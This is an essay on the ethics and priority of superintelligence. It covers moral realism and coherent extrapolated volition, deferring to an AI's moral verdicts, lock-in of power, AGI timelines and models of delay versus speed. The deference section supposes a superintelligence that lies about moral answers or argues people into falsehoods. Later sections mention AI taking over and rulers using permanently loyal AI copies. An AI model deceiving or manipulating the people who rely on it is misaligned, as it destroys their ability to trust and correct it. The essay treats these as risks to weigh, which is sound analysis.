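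The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, and is little guide to what is likely. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. That doesn't mean companies will build them. Today's developers train their models on human writing and on human ratings of their answers, which might produce something close to human values. The thesis shows only that we can't infer good behaviour from intelligence alone.

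### Is there anything for it to know better?

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, a superintelligence could know more about morality than we do, just as it could know more about geology. But it would need a way to find out which moral claims are true. Geologists can drill into the rock, while moral philosophers mostly test principles against their judgements about particular cases. A superintelligence trained on human writing would probably start from our judgements, and if those are badly wrong, it might only work out the consequences of our mistakes more thoroughly. Realists who think that morality resembles mathematics can be more optimistic, because greater reasoning ability clearly helps in mathematics.

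Anti-realists deny that there are independent moral truths of this kind, but they disagree about what follows. An error theorist, who thinks all moral claims are false, has to say there are no moral truths for a superintelligence to know. A relativist might say it could have a morality of its own, which would have no authority over anyone else.

Other philosophers think that what is right for us depends on what we would want if we knew all the facts and had considered all the arguments. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* sets out Yudkowsky's version of this view. On this view, a superintelligence could know better than a person what they ought to do, because it could predict what they would conclude on reflection. But it would have no authority to impose values that the person would reject no matter how long they reflected.

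On any of these views, a superintelligence could correct our factual mistakes and point out contradictions in what we believe. This could change our moral views a great deal, since many moral disputes depend partly on facts, such as whether fish feel pain or whether long prison sentences deter crime. The stronger claim, that it could overturn values we would keep after full reflection, requires moral realism and a reliable way for the system to discover moral truths. If several superintelligences with very different training reached the same surprising moral conclusions, that would be some evidence for the stronger claim.

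### Proposals to leave moral questions for later

According to Arbital, if the ancient Greeks had programmed their values into a superintelligence, they would have told it to aim for glorious deaths in battle. We might be making mistakes just as bad. Indirect normativity is a family of proposals for avoiding such mistakes. In *Indirect normativity*, Pablo defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions.

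The best-known proposal is coherent extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky (2004) explains it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with the example of Fred, who has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in one sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster, had grown closer to the people we wish we were, and had done that growing together. It would then act where the resulting wishes agree.

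Agreement here depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people share them, so a weak, confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Yudkowsky also wants the system to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this is probably a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecake we have, but may not be a good reason to fill our lives with it. The system should leave options open where humanity's future choices are unpredictable.

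Yudkowsky wants to prevent the programmers from deciding humanity's future, but admits that they would still choose the starting point. Arbital proposes including all living humans and leaving out the dead and animals, partly because humans who care about animals could use their share of influence to protect them. A commenter on the page objects that this choice isn't neutral. A rich person might prefer to weight people by their present influence, while someone with many children might want future generations to count. If the aim is to avoid conflict, equal weights could backfire, because they would reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

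The rule for settling disagreements can also go badly wrong. Bostrom once proposed a kind of parliament in which the parties bargain, and if they can't agree, a lottery makes one of them dictator. Thomas Cederborg noticed a flaw, which Yudkowsky accepts. Suppose that 99% of people would use this power to create a world worth 1 unit to everyone else, while 1% would create a hell worth −100. For the majority, the expected value of the lottery is

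$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01.$$

A world with no value would be slightly better. The malicious 1% could therefore demand control of all resources in return for not creating hell, and the majority would be better off agreeing.

Arbital also considers what to do if most people's extrapolated wishes would allow them to keep artificial people as slaves. It suggests a veto based on the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors, which would protect the artificial people but give a small group special power. The page calls coherent extrapolated volition far too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI and recommends starting with a system that performs limited tasks.

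According to a 2020 summary of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book, one option is to tell an AI to do whatever is morally right and rely on its superior abilities to find out what that is. Its designers would not have to decide whose wishes count, but they would have to decide what the AI should do if there is no moral truth, and whether to accept an answer they hated, such as that humans ought to be replaced by happier beings.

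The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill favour a "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself reasonably safe from existential catastrophe and then debate what kind of future to aim for before doing anything irreversible. The debate would last as long as needed, perhaps centuries. People would do the reflecting themselves, though they might use AI to help.

| Proposal | Whose views count | How to settle disagreements | What else people must judge beforehand |
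|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | All living humans, in Yudkowsky's version | Act where informed wishes agree, giving more weight to strong, clear ones | Which changes would improve a person's judgement, and whether anyone may veto the result |
| Doing what is morally right | Nobody's, since the AI looks for the moral truth | The AI decides | What "right" refers to, and whether to accept an unwelcome answer |
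| Long reflection | Everyone who may take part, which might or might not include digital minds | Debate, perhaps followed by a vote | Which acts are irreversible, who may prevent them, and when the reflection should end |

People would have to make all of these judgements with the morality they have now. This objection is not fatal, because people who write a constitution can also make mistakes and include a procedure for amending it. But a procedure may be unable to correct mistakes in its own design. If the designers give animals no say, and the humans who do have a say would not care about animals even after reflection, the animals will have no protection.

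### Acting on a verdict without understanding it

Suppose a superintelligence concludes that some ordinary practice is gravely wrong, but nobody can follow its reasons. Bostrom's book proposes that we should defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours. This is known on the EA Forum as the principle of epistemic deference.

Philosophers have long debated a similar question about human advisers, under the name of moral testimony. Alison Hills describes a woman, Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes him. Many people find this odd, though they wouldn't find it odd if she took his word for the time of a train.

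Hills's explanation is that we should want moral understanding as well as true beliefs. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain it and recognise the same wrong in a new case. Eleanor can do neither. She may do the right thing, but she isn't responding to the reasons that make it right.

Paulina Sliwa defends relying on moral testimony. She points out that people often seek moral advice, and that this is sensible when self-interest might bias their judgement. Karen Jones gives the example of a man who is bad at recognising sexism and has good reason to trust the judgement of the women he lives with. If he ignored them until he understood for himself, other people would be harmed.

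Hills is right that Eleanor lacks something valuable, but it would be strange to continue a practice that might be torture just because we did not yet understand the argument against it. We could stop the practice first and try to understand the argument later.

Knowing whether to trust the adviser is a more serious problem. We can check a doctor's record by seeing whether patients recover, but we have no comparable record for moral verdicts. We also need to know that the adviser is honest. Suppose people answer a certain kind of yes-or-no moral question correctly 70% of the time. A superintelligence would be right 99% of the time if it was honest, but would always give the wrong answer if it was not. If $h$ is the probability that it is honest, relying on it is more accurate only when

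$$0.99h > 0.70,$$

so $h$ must be above about 71%. By the orthogonality thesis, its intelligence alone can't assure us of that.

A superintelligence might be able to convince us of something false, so we can't safely judge its moral conclusions by whether its arguments convince us. Yudkowsky distinguishes between conclusions we would accept as soon as someone explained them, those we would accept only after a long education, and those we would find incomprehensible. He thinks a person who wants to help a friend should act only on conclusions the friend would readily accept, because people are too prone to interfere in each other's lives "for their own good".

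It could be reasonable to trust a superintelligence further than that if we had strong independent evidence of its honesty. Even then, if we couldn't understand its reasons, we should be more willing to follow a warning than an instruction to remake society, as long as stopping does little harm and we can start again later. Some warnings would be very harmful to follow, such as one against vaccinating children.

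Knowing the right answer also doesn't entitle anyone to impose it. We expect a judge who sends someone to prison to give reasons that the prisoner and the public can examine, even if the verdict is correct. A superintelligence that imposed its moral judgements without explaining them would fall short of this standard, however good they were.

### What to do while expecting better judgement

If a superintelligence could judge moral questions better than we can, that could be a reason to develop it sooner. If factory farming, or something that hardly anyone questions, is a moral catastrophe, then every year before we find out adds to the harm. But a superintelligence would help only if it knew the answer, told us honestly and people were willing to listen. Rushing its development would leave designers less time to make sure it was honest.

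It could also be a reason to wait, so that more people can think about which values to build in. People must use their own judgement to decide whether to build the first superintelligence, since they can't consult one beforehand. They can improve that judgement through debate, and perhaps with the help of AI systems too weak to take control. A delay would achieve little of this unless people used the time to think.

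The authority claim more directly supports keeping options open. A patient who will see a specialist next week can take a painkiller tonight, but has good reason to postpone an irreversible operation if waiting is safe. Likewise, anyone who thinks our values may need correcting should be wary of lock-in, especially of powerful systems whose goals nobody can change afterwards. The value of leaving such choices open depends on whether the later judgement will be better and whether anyone will still be able to act on it. Keeping options open may also require acting now, since a single developer in a hurry could close them for everyone else.

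## Should superintelligence come before other moral problems?

People who put superintelligence before other moral problems think that some decisions about it may be impossible to reverse, unlike a bad tax law, which a government can later repeal. They also think these decisions may have to be made within years. Their main concern is lock-in, which could determine, for a very long time, who holds power and which values persist.

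Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, made an influential version of this case in his 2021 blog series *The Most Important Century*. He argued that AI able to automate scientific research could well arrive this century, and that the civilisation that emerged from the resulting burst of technology might remain stable for billions of years.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give a more detailed argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Global research effort grows by less than 5% a year, but they estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. This faster growth makes little difference while AI does only a small part of the world's research. Once AI contributes about as much as people do, total research effort starts to grow at closer to AI's rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is likely to compress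 a century of technological progress into less than ten years.

To show what that would mean, they imagine the last century running at ten times its actual speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "filled with far more risks". Faster technological progress doesn't make people think or negotiate faster, so the effect would be like living through the actual century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

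### How power and values could become permanent

Regimes usually fall to threats from inside or outside, and AI might weaken both. Inside the country, a dictator depends on soldiers, police and officials, who can desert him. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that he would no longer need them if loyal machines could do their work. He could also store a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing his AI staff with fresh copies, so their loyalty would not fade over the generations.

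Foreign rivals are the other main threat. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a toy model of two economies on the same growth path, with one a step ahead of the other. Under ordinary exponential growth, with size $e^t$ at time $t$, the leader is always $e^{t+1}/e^t \approx 2.7$ times as large. But if growth itself speeds up, so that size is $e^{t^2}$, the ratio is

$$\frac{e^{(t+1)^2}}{e^{t^2}} = e^{2t+1},$$

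which is about 20 at $t=1$ and about 150 at $t=2$. The follower repeats everything the leader did, one step later, and still falls further behind. A country in the leader's position might become a world government without fighting a war.

The model leaves out spies, copied software and rivals who attack while they still can, so it shows only how a small lead could become decisive. But a decisive lead, together with obedient machines at home, would remove much of what has ended regimes in the past.

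MacAskill and Moorhouse base their argument on more than lock-in and extinction. They call a development a grand challenge if decisions about handling it change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth of the difference in value between immediate painless extinction and the best outcome people could achieve together. Their list includes new weapons, rights for digital minds and the ownership of resources in space. Someone who cares only about the next few decades can apply the same test to those decades. In a later essay, *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill urges the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, to make the transition to a world with AGI one of its central concerns.

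People can also accept the case without wanting a huge future population. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) argues that people whose main aim is to prevent suffering should focus on AI too, because it could go badly in ways that involve suffering on a vast scale.

### Doubts about the speed

The case for urgency is weaker if AI improves slowly or takes decades to change society. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that its defenders have not properly supported their assumptions about growth. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, a claim that AI will far surpass the most intelligent person within years or months needs extraordinary evidence.

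How much we expect an AI system to improve itself depends heavily on whether we assume its rate of improvement will hold steady. Suppose a system raises its own ability by 20%, by some measure. If each later round also adds 20%, fifty rounds multiply its ability by about 9,100. But if each round's percentage gain is only four fifths of the previous one, its ability never reaches three times the starting level, however many rounds it completes.

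Thorstad's objection is a good reply to anyone who assumes runaway self-improvement, but it is weaker against the argument about lock-in. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that people could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country, and that this danger would arrive before that of AI taking over by itself. Their argument about research also depends mainly on the amount of AI labour. A million copies of a competent researcher could get a lot done even if none of them became a genius, though they might have to wait for slow experiments.

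The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different doubt in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet. Those technologies took decades to change the world because organisations had to change how they worked before they could benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect even very capable AI to spread at a similar pace, which would give people time to adapt and stay in control.

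That seems right for hospitals and courts. But an AI company can start using its own model for research the day training ends, and a government that fears a rival may not wait for a decade of trials before automating its weapons. Lock-in is also most likely to begin in these settings. Commercial adoption hasn't been especially slow so far, either, since leading AI companies' revenue in 2025 exceeded what Epoch AI's forecasters predicted.

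### When forecasters expect AGI

Arrival forecasts differ partly because people are forecasting different things. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord compares several forecasts, including those of Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Epoch AI co-founder Ege Erdil, and adds his own. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel a similar question in April and May 2026.

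| Forecaster | What counts as arrival | Median date | Range or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% chance of a date between 2027 and some time after 2050 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 | 80% chance of a date between 3 and 100 years away |
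| Erdil | AI that can do all remote work | 2045 | |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 | Only if AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gives 80% |

The panel's date is easy to misread. If there is an 80% chance of AGI this century, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%. Kokotajlo's median can mislead in the other direction. He thinks 2028 is the most likely year, but gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then and a 10% chance that it will arrive after 2050.

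Ord concludes that it's a mistake to join a "short timelines" or "long timelines" camp, because well-informed people disagree so much and most of them are very unsure. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. If a mayor heard that the volcano beside her town had a 20% chance of erupting next year, it would be unreasonable for her either to plan as if it would stay quiet or to cancel every plan for the following decade.

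Treating AGI as urgent therefore requires only a substantial chance that it will come soon. All of these figures are judgements, and forecasters have predicted AI advances both too early and too late. But to justify ignoring AGI for the next ten years, someone would have to be much more confident than any of these forecasters that it is far away.

### Is our time so special?

Parfit wrote that we live during "the hinge of history", and that the next few centuries will be its most dangerous and decisive period. MacAskill (2020) argues in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* that we should be suspicious of this idea. He measures people's influence at a given time by how much expected good they can do by spending a unit of resources directly. If people in 2200 will be able to do more good with each pound than we can, we should invest our money and leave it to them. At a 5% real return, it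 would grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years.

MacAskill's first argument starts from how unlikely it is that any particular people would be the most influential. Suppose a hundred trillion people are still to come. If you knew nothing about your place among them, your chance of being one of the million most influential would be

$$\frac{10^6}{10^{14}} = \frac{1}{100{,}000{,}000}.$$

Raising that chance to one in ten would take evidence that favours the idea by a factor of about ten million. A well-run medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance provides a factor of about three, and the arguments about superintelligence are much more informal than a trial. MacAskill thinks that if we conclude we are at the hinge of history, we have probably made a mistake, just as we should suspect that a pack of cards dealt in perfect order was never shuffled.

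His second argument is that people have gained influence as they have learned more. An educated European in 1600 might have believed that witches could summon storms and that slavery was natural. He would have done more good by leaving his money to us than by spending it on his own idea of a better world, and our descendants will probably think the same about us.

MacAskill also gives reasons to think the present is unusually influential. Everyone still lives on one planet, so one person can influence a large part of civilisation. The economy is also growing at a rate that can't last. If it grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would reach $10^{19}$ times its present size for every atom in the galaxy. Fast growth makes us more likely to come across a decisive technology. He concludes that the most influential people may well live in the next few thousand years, but probably not now. In his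 first version of the argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he had the impression that many longtermists would give this century more than a 30% chance of being the most influential.

Andreas Mogensen rejects both arguments in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*. He objects that the first replaces the traditional claim with a different one. Parfit was talking about a period of several centuries, not the million most influential individuals. Mogensen also objects that MacAskill's definition of influence is too ambiguous for the second argument to work.

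The starting figure of one in a hundred million also doesn't account for how few people have been born so far. That number is only about a hundred billion, so if a hundred trillion people are still to come, we are extremely early. If the million most influential people all live this early, the figure becomes one in a hundred thousand. That is still low, but it takes a thousand times less evidence to overcome.

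Besides, many opportunities can't be saved for later. A donor can invest her money for people in 2200, but a member of parliament who votes on a law about military AI this year can't pass that vote on to a later generation. Even the donor's plan works only if nobody seizes the fund and its trustees still share her aims after AGI arrives. So MacAskill's argument gives us good reason to doubt that our time matters more than all others, but a much weaker reason to put off work on AI. His later work with Moorhouse is consistent with this, because their test for a grand challenge doesn't require our time to be the most influential.

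### Small chances and huge stakes

AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates the social effects of algorithms, rejects the reasoning that often puts superintelligence first. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp object that under this reasoning even a 1% chance, multiplied by a practically infinite number of future people, outweighs anything that affects only the present. They add that the probabilities are expert opinions, not observed frequencies, and that the calculation leaves out dignity and basic rights because they are hard to quantify.

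Whether this objection succeeds depends on how small the chance is. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, in which just over half gave at least a 10% chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI will lead to extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. Müller and Spielkamp are right that this is only opinion, but a 10% chance isn't tiny. The calculation also works without counting future generations. If there were a 10% chance that AI would kill all 8 billion people now alive, a programme that cut that chance to 9.9% would save 8 million of them in expectation.

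The chance that one person's work makes the difference can still be tiny. Suppose 10,000 researchers working together could reduce the risk from 10% to 9%. On average, each of them reduces it by one in a million. If they all ignored chances that small, nobody would do the work and the risk would stay at 10%. Ignoring tiny chances is therefore a bad rule when many people can contribute to the same result.

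This defence needs good evidence that the joint effort works. If nobody can tell whether 10,000 researchers would reduce the risk at all, then the one-in-a-million figure for a single researcher is a guess, and almost any guess can look decisive when multiplied by a very large number of future lives. MacAskill himself says that we have no good theory of how to evaluate tiny probabilities of enormous value. It would be unwise to let such a calculation settle the matter alone, especially if the other evidence is weak.

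Müller and Spielkamp are also right that some duties don't belong in this calculation. If a welfare office uses software that wrongly cuts off disabled claimants' benefits, it owes them a correction now, however likely superintelligence is. But a donor who gives to AI safety research instead of a hospital doesn't normally violate anyone's rights, so she still needs some way to compare the two.

They also complain that people who treat AGI as inevitable assume the outcome of a political choice. This is a fair criticism of some company leaders. But if people can choose whether to build AGI, that is a reason to pay AGI more attention, because the choice could be among the most important they make.

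### Does it distract from present harms?

Critics often say that talk of superintelligence distracts attention from harms AI is already causing, such as discrimination and misinformation. The complaint became common in 2023, after two widely publicised open letters about the dangers of advanced AI. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, treats whether this distraction occurs as an empirical question, as Lazar does. A frightening story about superintelligence might make people take AI more seriously, so that discrimination gets a smaller share of a much larger total amount of attention.

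Häggström reports two early studies. Grunewald found that various measures of the attention and resources going to AI ethics in 2023 rose substantially after the letters. Much else happened that year, including the release of GPT-4, so the letters may not have been the cause. Friedrich found in an experiment that people became more supportive of action on present harms after reading about the dangers of advanced AI. Häggström considers neither study conclusive, but both count against the confident claim that one subject crowds out the other.

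Money is different because a donor can't spend the same dollar twice. David Thorstad argues in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, that the singularity hypothesis has diverted hundreds of millions of dollars from proven ways of helping people. Müller and Spielkamp report that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. If the Against Malaria Foundation could have used all of that money equally well, its bednets would have saved about 75,000 children, at about $4,500 per life.

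The 75,000 lives that the bednets would have saved are a very large loss, but they are about one in 107,000 of the people now alive. If the research lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than one in 107,000, it saved more lives in expectation than the bednets would have, even ignoring future generations. Nobody has measured whether it did, so a donor who chooses the research gives up a benefit backed by good evidence for one that she can only judge to be larger.

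Müller and Spielkamp also suspect that companies like talking about distant dangers because these don't threaten their current business. That is a good reason to check what companies do about present harms, but it doesn't show how serious the distant dangers are.

### Projects that take years to pay off

AGI could also affect the value of work that has nothing to do with AI. Suppose a charity is considering a research project that would take 15 years to pay off, and that AGI would wipe out most of its value if it came first. Let $h$ be the yearly chance of AGI, $n$ the number of years until the project matures, and $s$ the share of its value that survives if AGI arrives before then. The project's expected worth, as a share of its full benefit, is

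$$V = (1-h)^n + s\,[1-(1-h)^n].$$

The project has a 0.21 chance of maturing before AGI if the yearly chance of AGI is 10%, and a 0.74 chance if it is 2%. If a fifth of the project's value survives AGI, its expected value is 0.36 of the full benefit at the 10% rate and 0.79 at the 2% rate. The next table gives the results for other projects under the same assumption.

| Years until the project pays off | Expected worth if AGI has a 2% yearly chance | Expected worth if AGI has a 10% yearly chance |
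|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 15 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| 30 | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The 15-year project would need a full benefit about 2.7 times as large to be as good as a project with the same cost and an immediate benefit, if the yearly chance is 10%. If the yearly chance is 2%, the full benefit would need to be only about 1.3 times as large.

The two rates roughly span the current disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel suggests a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, or about 2% a year. Ord's median of 2038 implies about 6% a year, and Kokotajlo's median of 2030 implies about 16%. But a constant 16% rate would leave less than a 2% chance of AGI arriving after 2050, and Kokotajlo gives 10%, so long projects are worth more on his actual forecast than the simple formula suggests.

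The share of a project's value that survives AGI matters as much as the date AGI arrives. If four fifths of the 15-year project's value survived, the project would be worth 0.84 of its full benefit even at the 10% rate. A list of promising drug molecules might lose nearly all its value if AGI could produce a better one in a week, but a network of rural clinics could keep most of its value because someone would still have to get the new drugs to patients.

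Ord thinks people who work on AI risk underrate slow projects. He once decided against writing another book because it would take about five years to have an effect. Since he gives only a one in five chance of transformative AI within that time, he now thinks the book would keep about 80% of its value. He guesses that if a person's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will still be their best option about half the time once they account for AGI. However, work on AI safety may do more good now, while few people are doing it, than later.

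### Can we leave other problems to AI?

Some people argue that if superintelligence will solve our other problems, we should stop working on them. This argument requires superintelligence to arrive soon, people to keep control of it, and those in control to choose to use it on the problem in question. For example, if there is a 50% chance that it arrives within 15 years, a 70% chance that people then keep control of it, and a 60% chance that they then use it to end poverty in the poorest countries, the chance of all three is only 21%.

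Using this argument to support work on AI safety also creates a tension, because the more likely AI is to go badly, the stronger the case for that work, but the less we can rely on AI to solve everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that we can leave some problems until later, such as the manual search for new drugs. But they argue that others need attention sooner. A group might use AI to seize power before anyone has a superintelligence to consult. Some agreements are also possible only before anyone knows who will win. Two rival powers might agree to share the world's resources because each prefers a guaranteed 20% to a 20% chance of having them all, but once one of them has superintelligence, it has no reason to sign.

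Expecting AGI is a reason to favour health interventions that work quickly. A child who dies of malaria this year can't benefit from a cure in 2040, and a bednet protects her straight away, so it loses very little value in the table. Slow laboratory research could lose more value if AGI speeds it up, though MacAskill and Moorhouse expect drug development to speed up less than mathematics or computer science because it depends on slow and expensive experiments. Training people to run clinical trials may therefore be a better long-term investment than searching for new drug molecules.

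Poverty is harder to leave to AI, because the world could become much richer without the poor receiving anything. If machines do most of the work, most income will go to whoever owns the machines and the land, unless governments redistribute it. People who live on wages in countries with few such owners could end up worse off. Giving cash to poor families helps them now, whatever happens later. Legal work to secure poor people's ownership of their land takes longer, but AGI might make that work more valuable.

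Animals raise the question of values more directly. Farms slaughter more than 70 billion chickens a year. A superintelligence might invent cheap meat that requires no animals, but people would have to want it. In *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI*, Bentham's Bulldog worries more about lasting moral errors after AGI than about extinction. He is more concerned about wild animals than farm animals, because most people already dislike farm animals' suffering but accept wild animals' suffering as natural. He also fears that people would ignore unwelcome moral advice from an AI, as they often ignore such advice now. If present attitudes are likely to become permanent, persuading people to care about animals before AGI could be worth far more than doing so afterwards. We don't know that attitudes will last, but the possibility is a reason to keep working on animal welfare.

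Climate work looks weakest in the table, because much of its benefit comes decades later. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that AI's contribution to solving climate change will far outweigh the energy it uses. Müller and Spielkamp ask what will happen if AI delivers fusion power too late, and note that it might do nothing about the water that data centres use. Very cheap energy could also warm the planet directly. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight that falls on Earth, their heat alone would raise the planet's temperature by about 25 degrees.

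Cutting emissions is most valuable if AGI comes late or disappoints, and most of the forecasts above give a good chance that AGI is at least 15 years away. A government that abandoned its climate policy because it expected superintelligence by 2035 would be betting its citizens' welfare on one of the earlier dates.

How much effort a person should move to AI depends on what she can do about it. MacAskill points out that a farmer in the Central African Republic has no access to the opportunities that might make this a decisive time. A nurse who runs a good malaria clinic would probably help more people by staying there than by retraining as an AI researcher. A government lawyer who has spent her career on weapons treaties might do more good by drafting limits on automated armies, and she should probably start soon.

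## What would delay cost or gain for future generations?

People who agree that AGI is a high priority can still disagree about whether to speed it up or delay it. A delay would postpone whatever good AGI would bring future generations, but could also make those generations more likely to exist and live well. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) compared these two effects for technology in general, and the usual longtermist case for delaying AGI starts from his comparison.

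### Lives lost per second

Stars are already burning through energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support people living good lives. To estimate how much a delay wastes, Bostrom considers the Virgo Supercluster, a huge group of galaxies that includes our own. It has roughly $10^{13}$ stars. He estimates that a computer built around one star could perform $10^{42}$ operations a second, and that a human brain performs at most about $10^{17}$. The supercluster could therefore support

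$$\frac{10^{13}\times 10^{42}}{10^{17}} = 10^{38}$$

simulated people at once. If each of them lives for a century, a century's delay in settling the supercluster costs $10^{38}$ lives. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so the cost is about $3\times10^{28}$ lives a second. Bostrom's own figure is $10^{29}$, about three times too high, but his argument would survive much larger errors.

Someone who doubts that software could be a person can use his more cautious estimate. If each star supported 10 billion biological humans, every second of delay would mean about $3\times10^{13}$ fewer lives, about 300 times the number of people born so far.

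These figures seem to make speed more important than almost anything else. Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian should put safety first, because a catastrophe that stopped us from ever settling the stars would cost far more than a late start. Let $p$ be the chance that humanity gets there, $N$ the value of each year once it does, and $T$ the number of years available. The expected value of the future is then $pNT$. A delay of $d$ years that raises $p$ by $\Delta$ changes this to $(p+\Delta)N(T-d)$, which is an improvement if

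$$d < \frac{T\Delta}{p+\Delta}.$$

The number of people the stars could support multiplies the loss from delay and the loss from catastrophe equally, so it gives no reason to favour speed over safety. The comparison depends instead on time. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades.

If the future lasts a billion years and humanity is almost certain to reach it, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to $0.01 \times 10^9$, or 10 million, years. If the chance is only 80%, the same increase would justify about 12 million years, because delay loses nothing in the cases where humanity fails anyway. By the same reasoning, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival by more than about one in a hundred million.

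The reference entry *Astronomical waste* points out that the phrase strictly means the value lost through delay. People often use it instead to mean the value that extinction would destroy, which on Bostrom's argument is far larger.

The figure of 10 million years depends on the assumption that the future will be very long. If civilisation lasted a thousand years on average after reaching maturity, a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival would be worth about ten years of delay. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues from this dependence against the view that reducing existential risk matters overwhelmingly. According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary, he finds that the case for reducing the risk is stronger when the risk is lower. As in Tarsney's model, surviving one danger is worth little if another soon follows.

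Discounting has a similar effect. Bostrom says his conclusion could allow for some discounting of future goods, but the rate would have to be tiny. A planner who values each year 1% less than the one before values an endless future about as much as a hundred undiscounted years. She would therefore accept a delay of up to about one year to raise the chance of survival by one percentage point.

### Surviving the wait

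Bostrom's arithmetic leaves out one cost of delay, which is that people have to survive until AGI arrives. Suppose AGI launched today would carry a 20% risk of existential catastrophe. Suppose also that the background risk from all other dangers is 0.1% a year, and that a safe AGI would remove it. Launching now gives humanity an 80% chance of lasting survival. If people wait ten years, their chance of getting through the wait is $0.999^{10}$, or about 99%, so the delay costs them about one percent of their chance of survival. If the AGI risk has fallen to $a$ by then, waiting was the better choice only if

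$$0.99(1-a) > 0.80,$$

which means that $a$ must be below about 19.2%. Ten years of safety work has to reduce the risk by about 0.8 of a percentage point, or 0.08 points a year.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, estimates that a year of research would reduce existential risk by about one percentage point, about twelve times what the example requires. The estimate assumes that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that making one safe would take about 50 years of steady progress. McAleese calls both guesses very uncertain. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, the delay in the example would still have a slight net benefit.

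McAleese takes figures for dangers other than AI from Ord's book *The Precipice* and separates state risks from step risks. State risks, such as an asteroid strike or a nuclear war, build up for as long as we are exposed to them, while step risks come with particular events, such as the invention of a new weapon. State risks add up to only about 0.003% a year, so if they were the only other danger, humanity could delay AGI for centuries. The step risks from technologies other than AI are much larger, at about 8% over the century, or a little under 0.1% a year if spread evenly, so the background risk in the example is reasonable.

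But step risks don't arrive evenly. Suppose a ten-year delay means that people master a dangerous kind of biotechnology before they have a superintelligence to help them handle it, and that this carries a one-off risk of 3%. If that is the only background risk, the AGI risk now has to fall below 17.5% for the delay to reduce the total risk. This is the best safety argument for developing AGI early. If a safe superintelligence comes first, people face one great danger instead of several. McAleese would prefer to slow all the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones, but admits that this would take a level of cooperation that may be hard to achieve.

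A simple model shows how long it would be best to wait. Let $b$ be the yearly background risk and $a(t)$ the risk from AGI launched in year $t$. The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is

$$P(t) = e^{-bt}\,[1-a(t)].$$

Waiting a little longer raises $P$ as long as the chance that AGI is safe is growing, in proportion, faster than $b$. If the AGI risk shrinks at a steady yearly rate $k$, the best time to launch is when it has fallen to

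$$a^* = \frac{b}{b+k}.$$

The table applies this to an AGI that would carry a 20% risk today.

| Background risk per year ($b$) | Rate at which AGI risk shrinks per year ($k$) | AGI risk at the best time to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 1.0% | 30 years |
| 0.1% | 2% | 4.8% | 72 years |
| 1% | 10% | 9.1% | 8 years |
| 1% | 2% | 33% | None |

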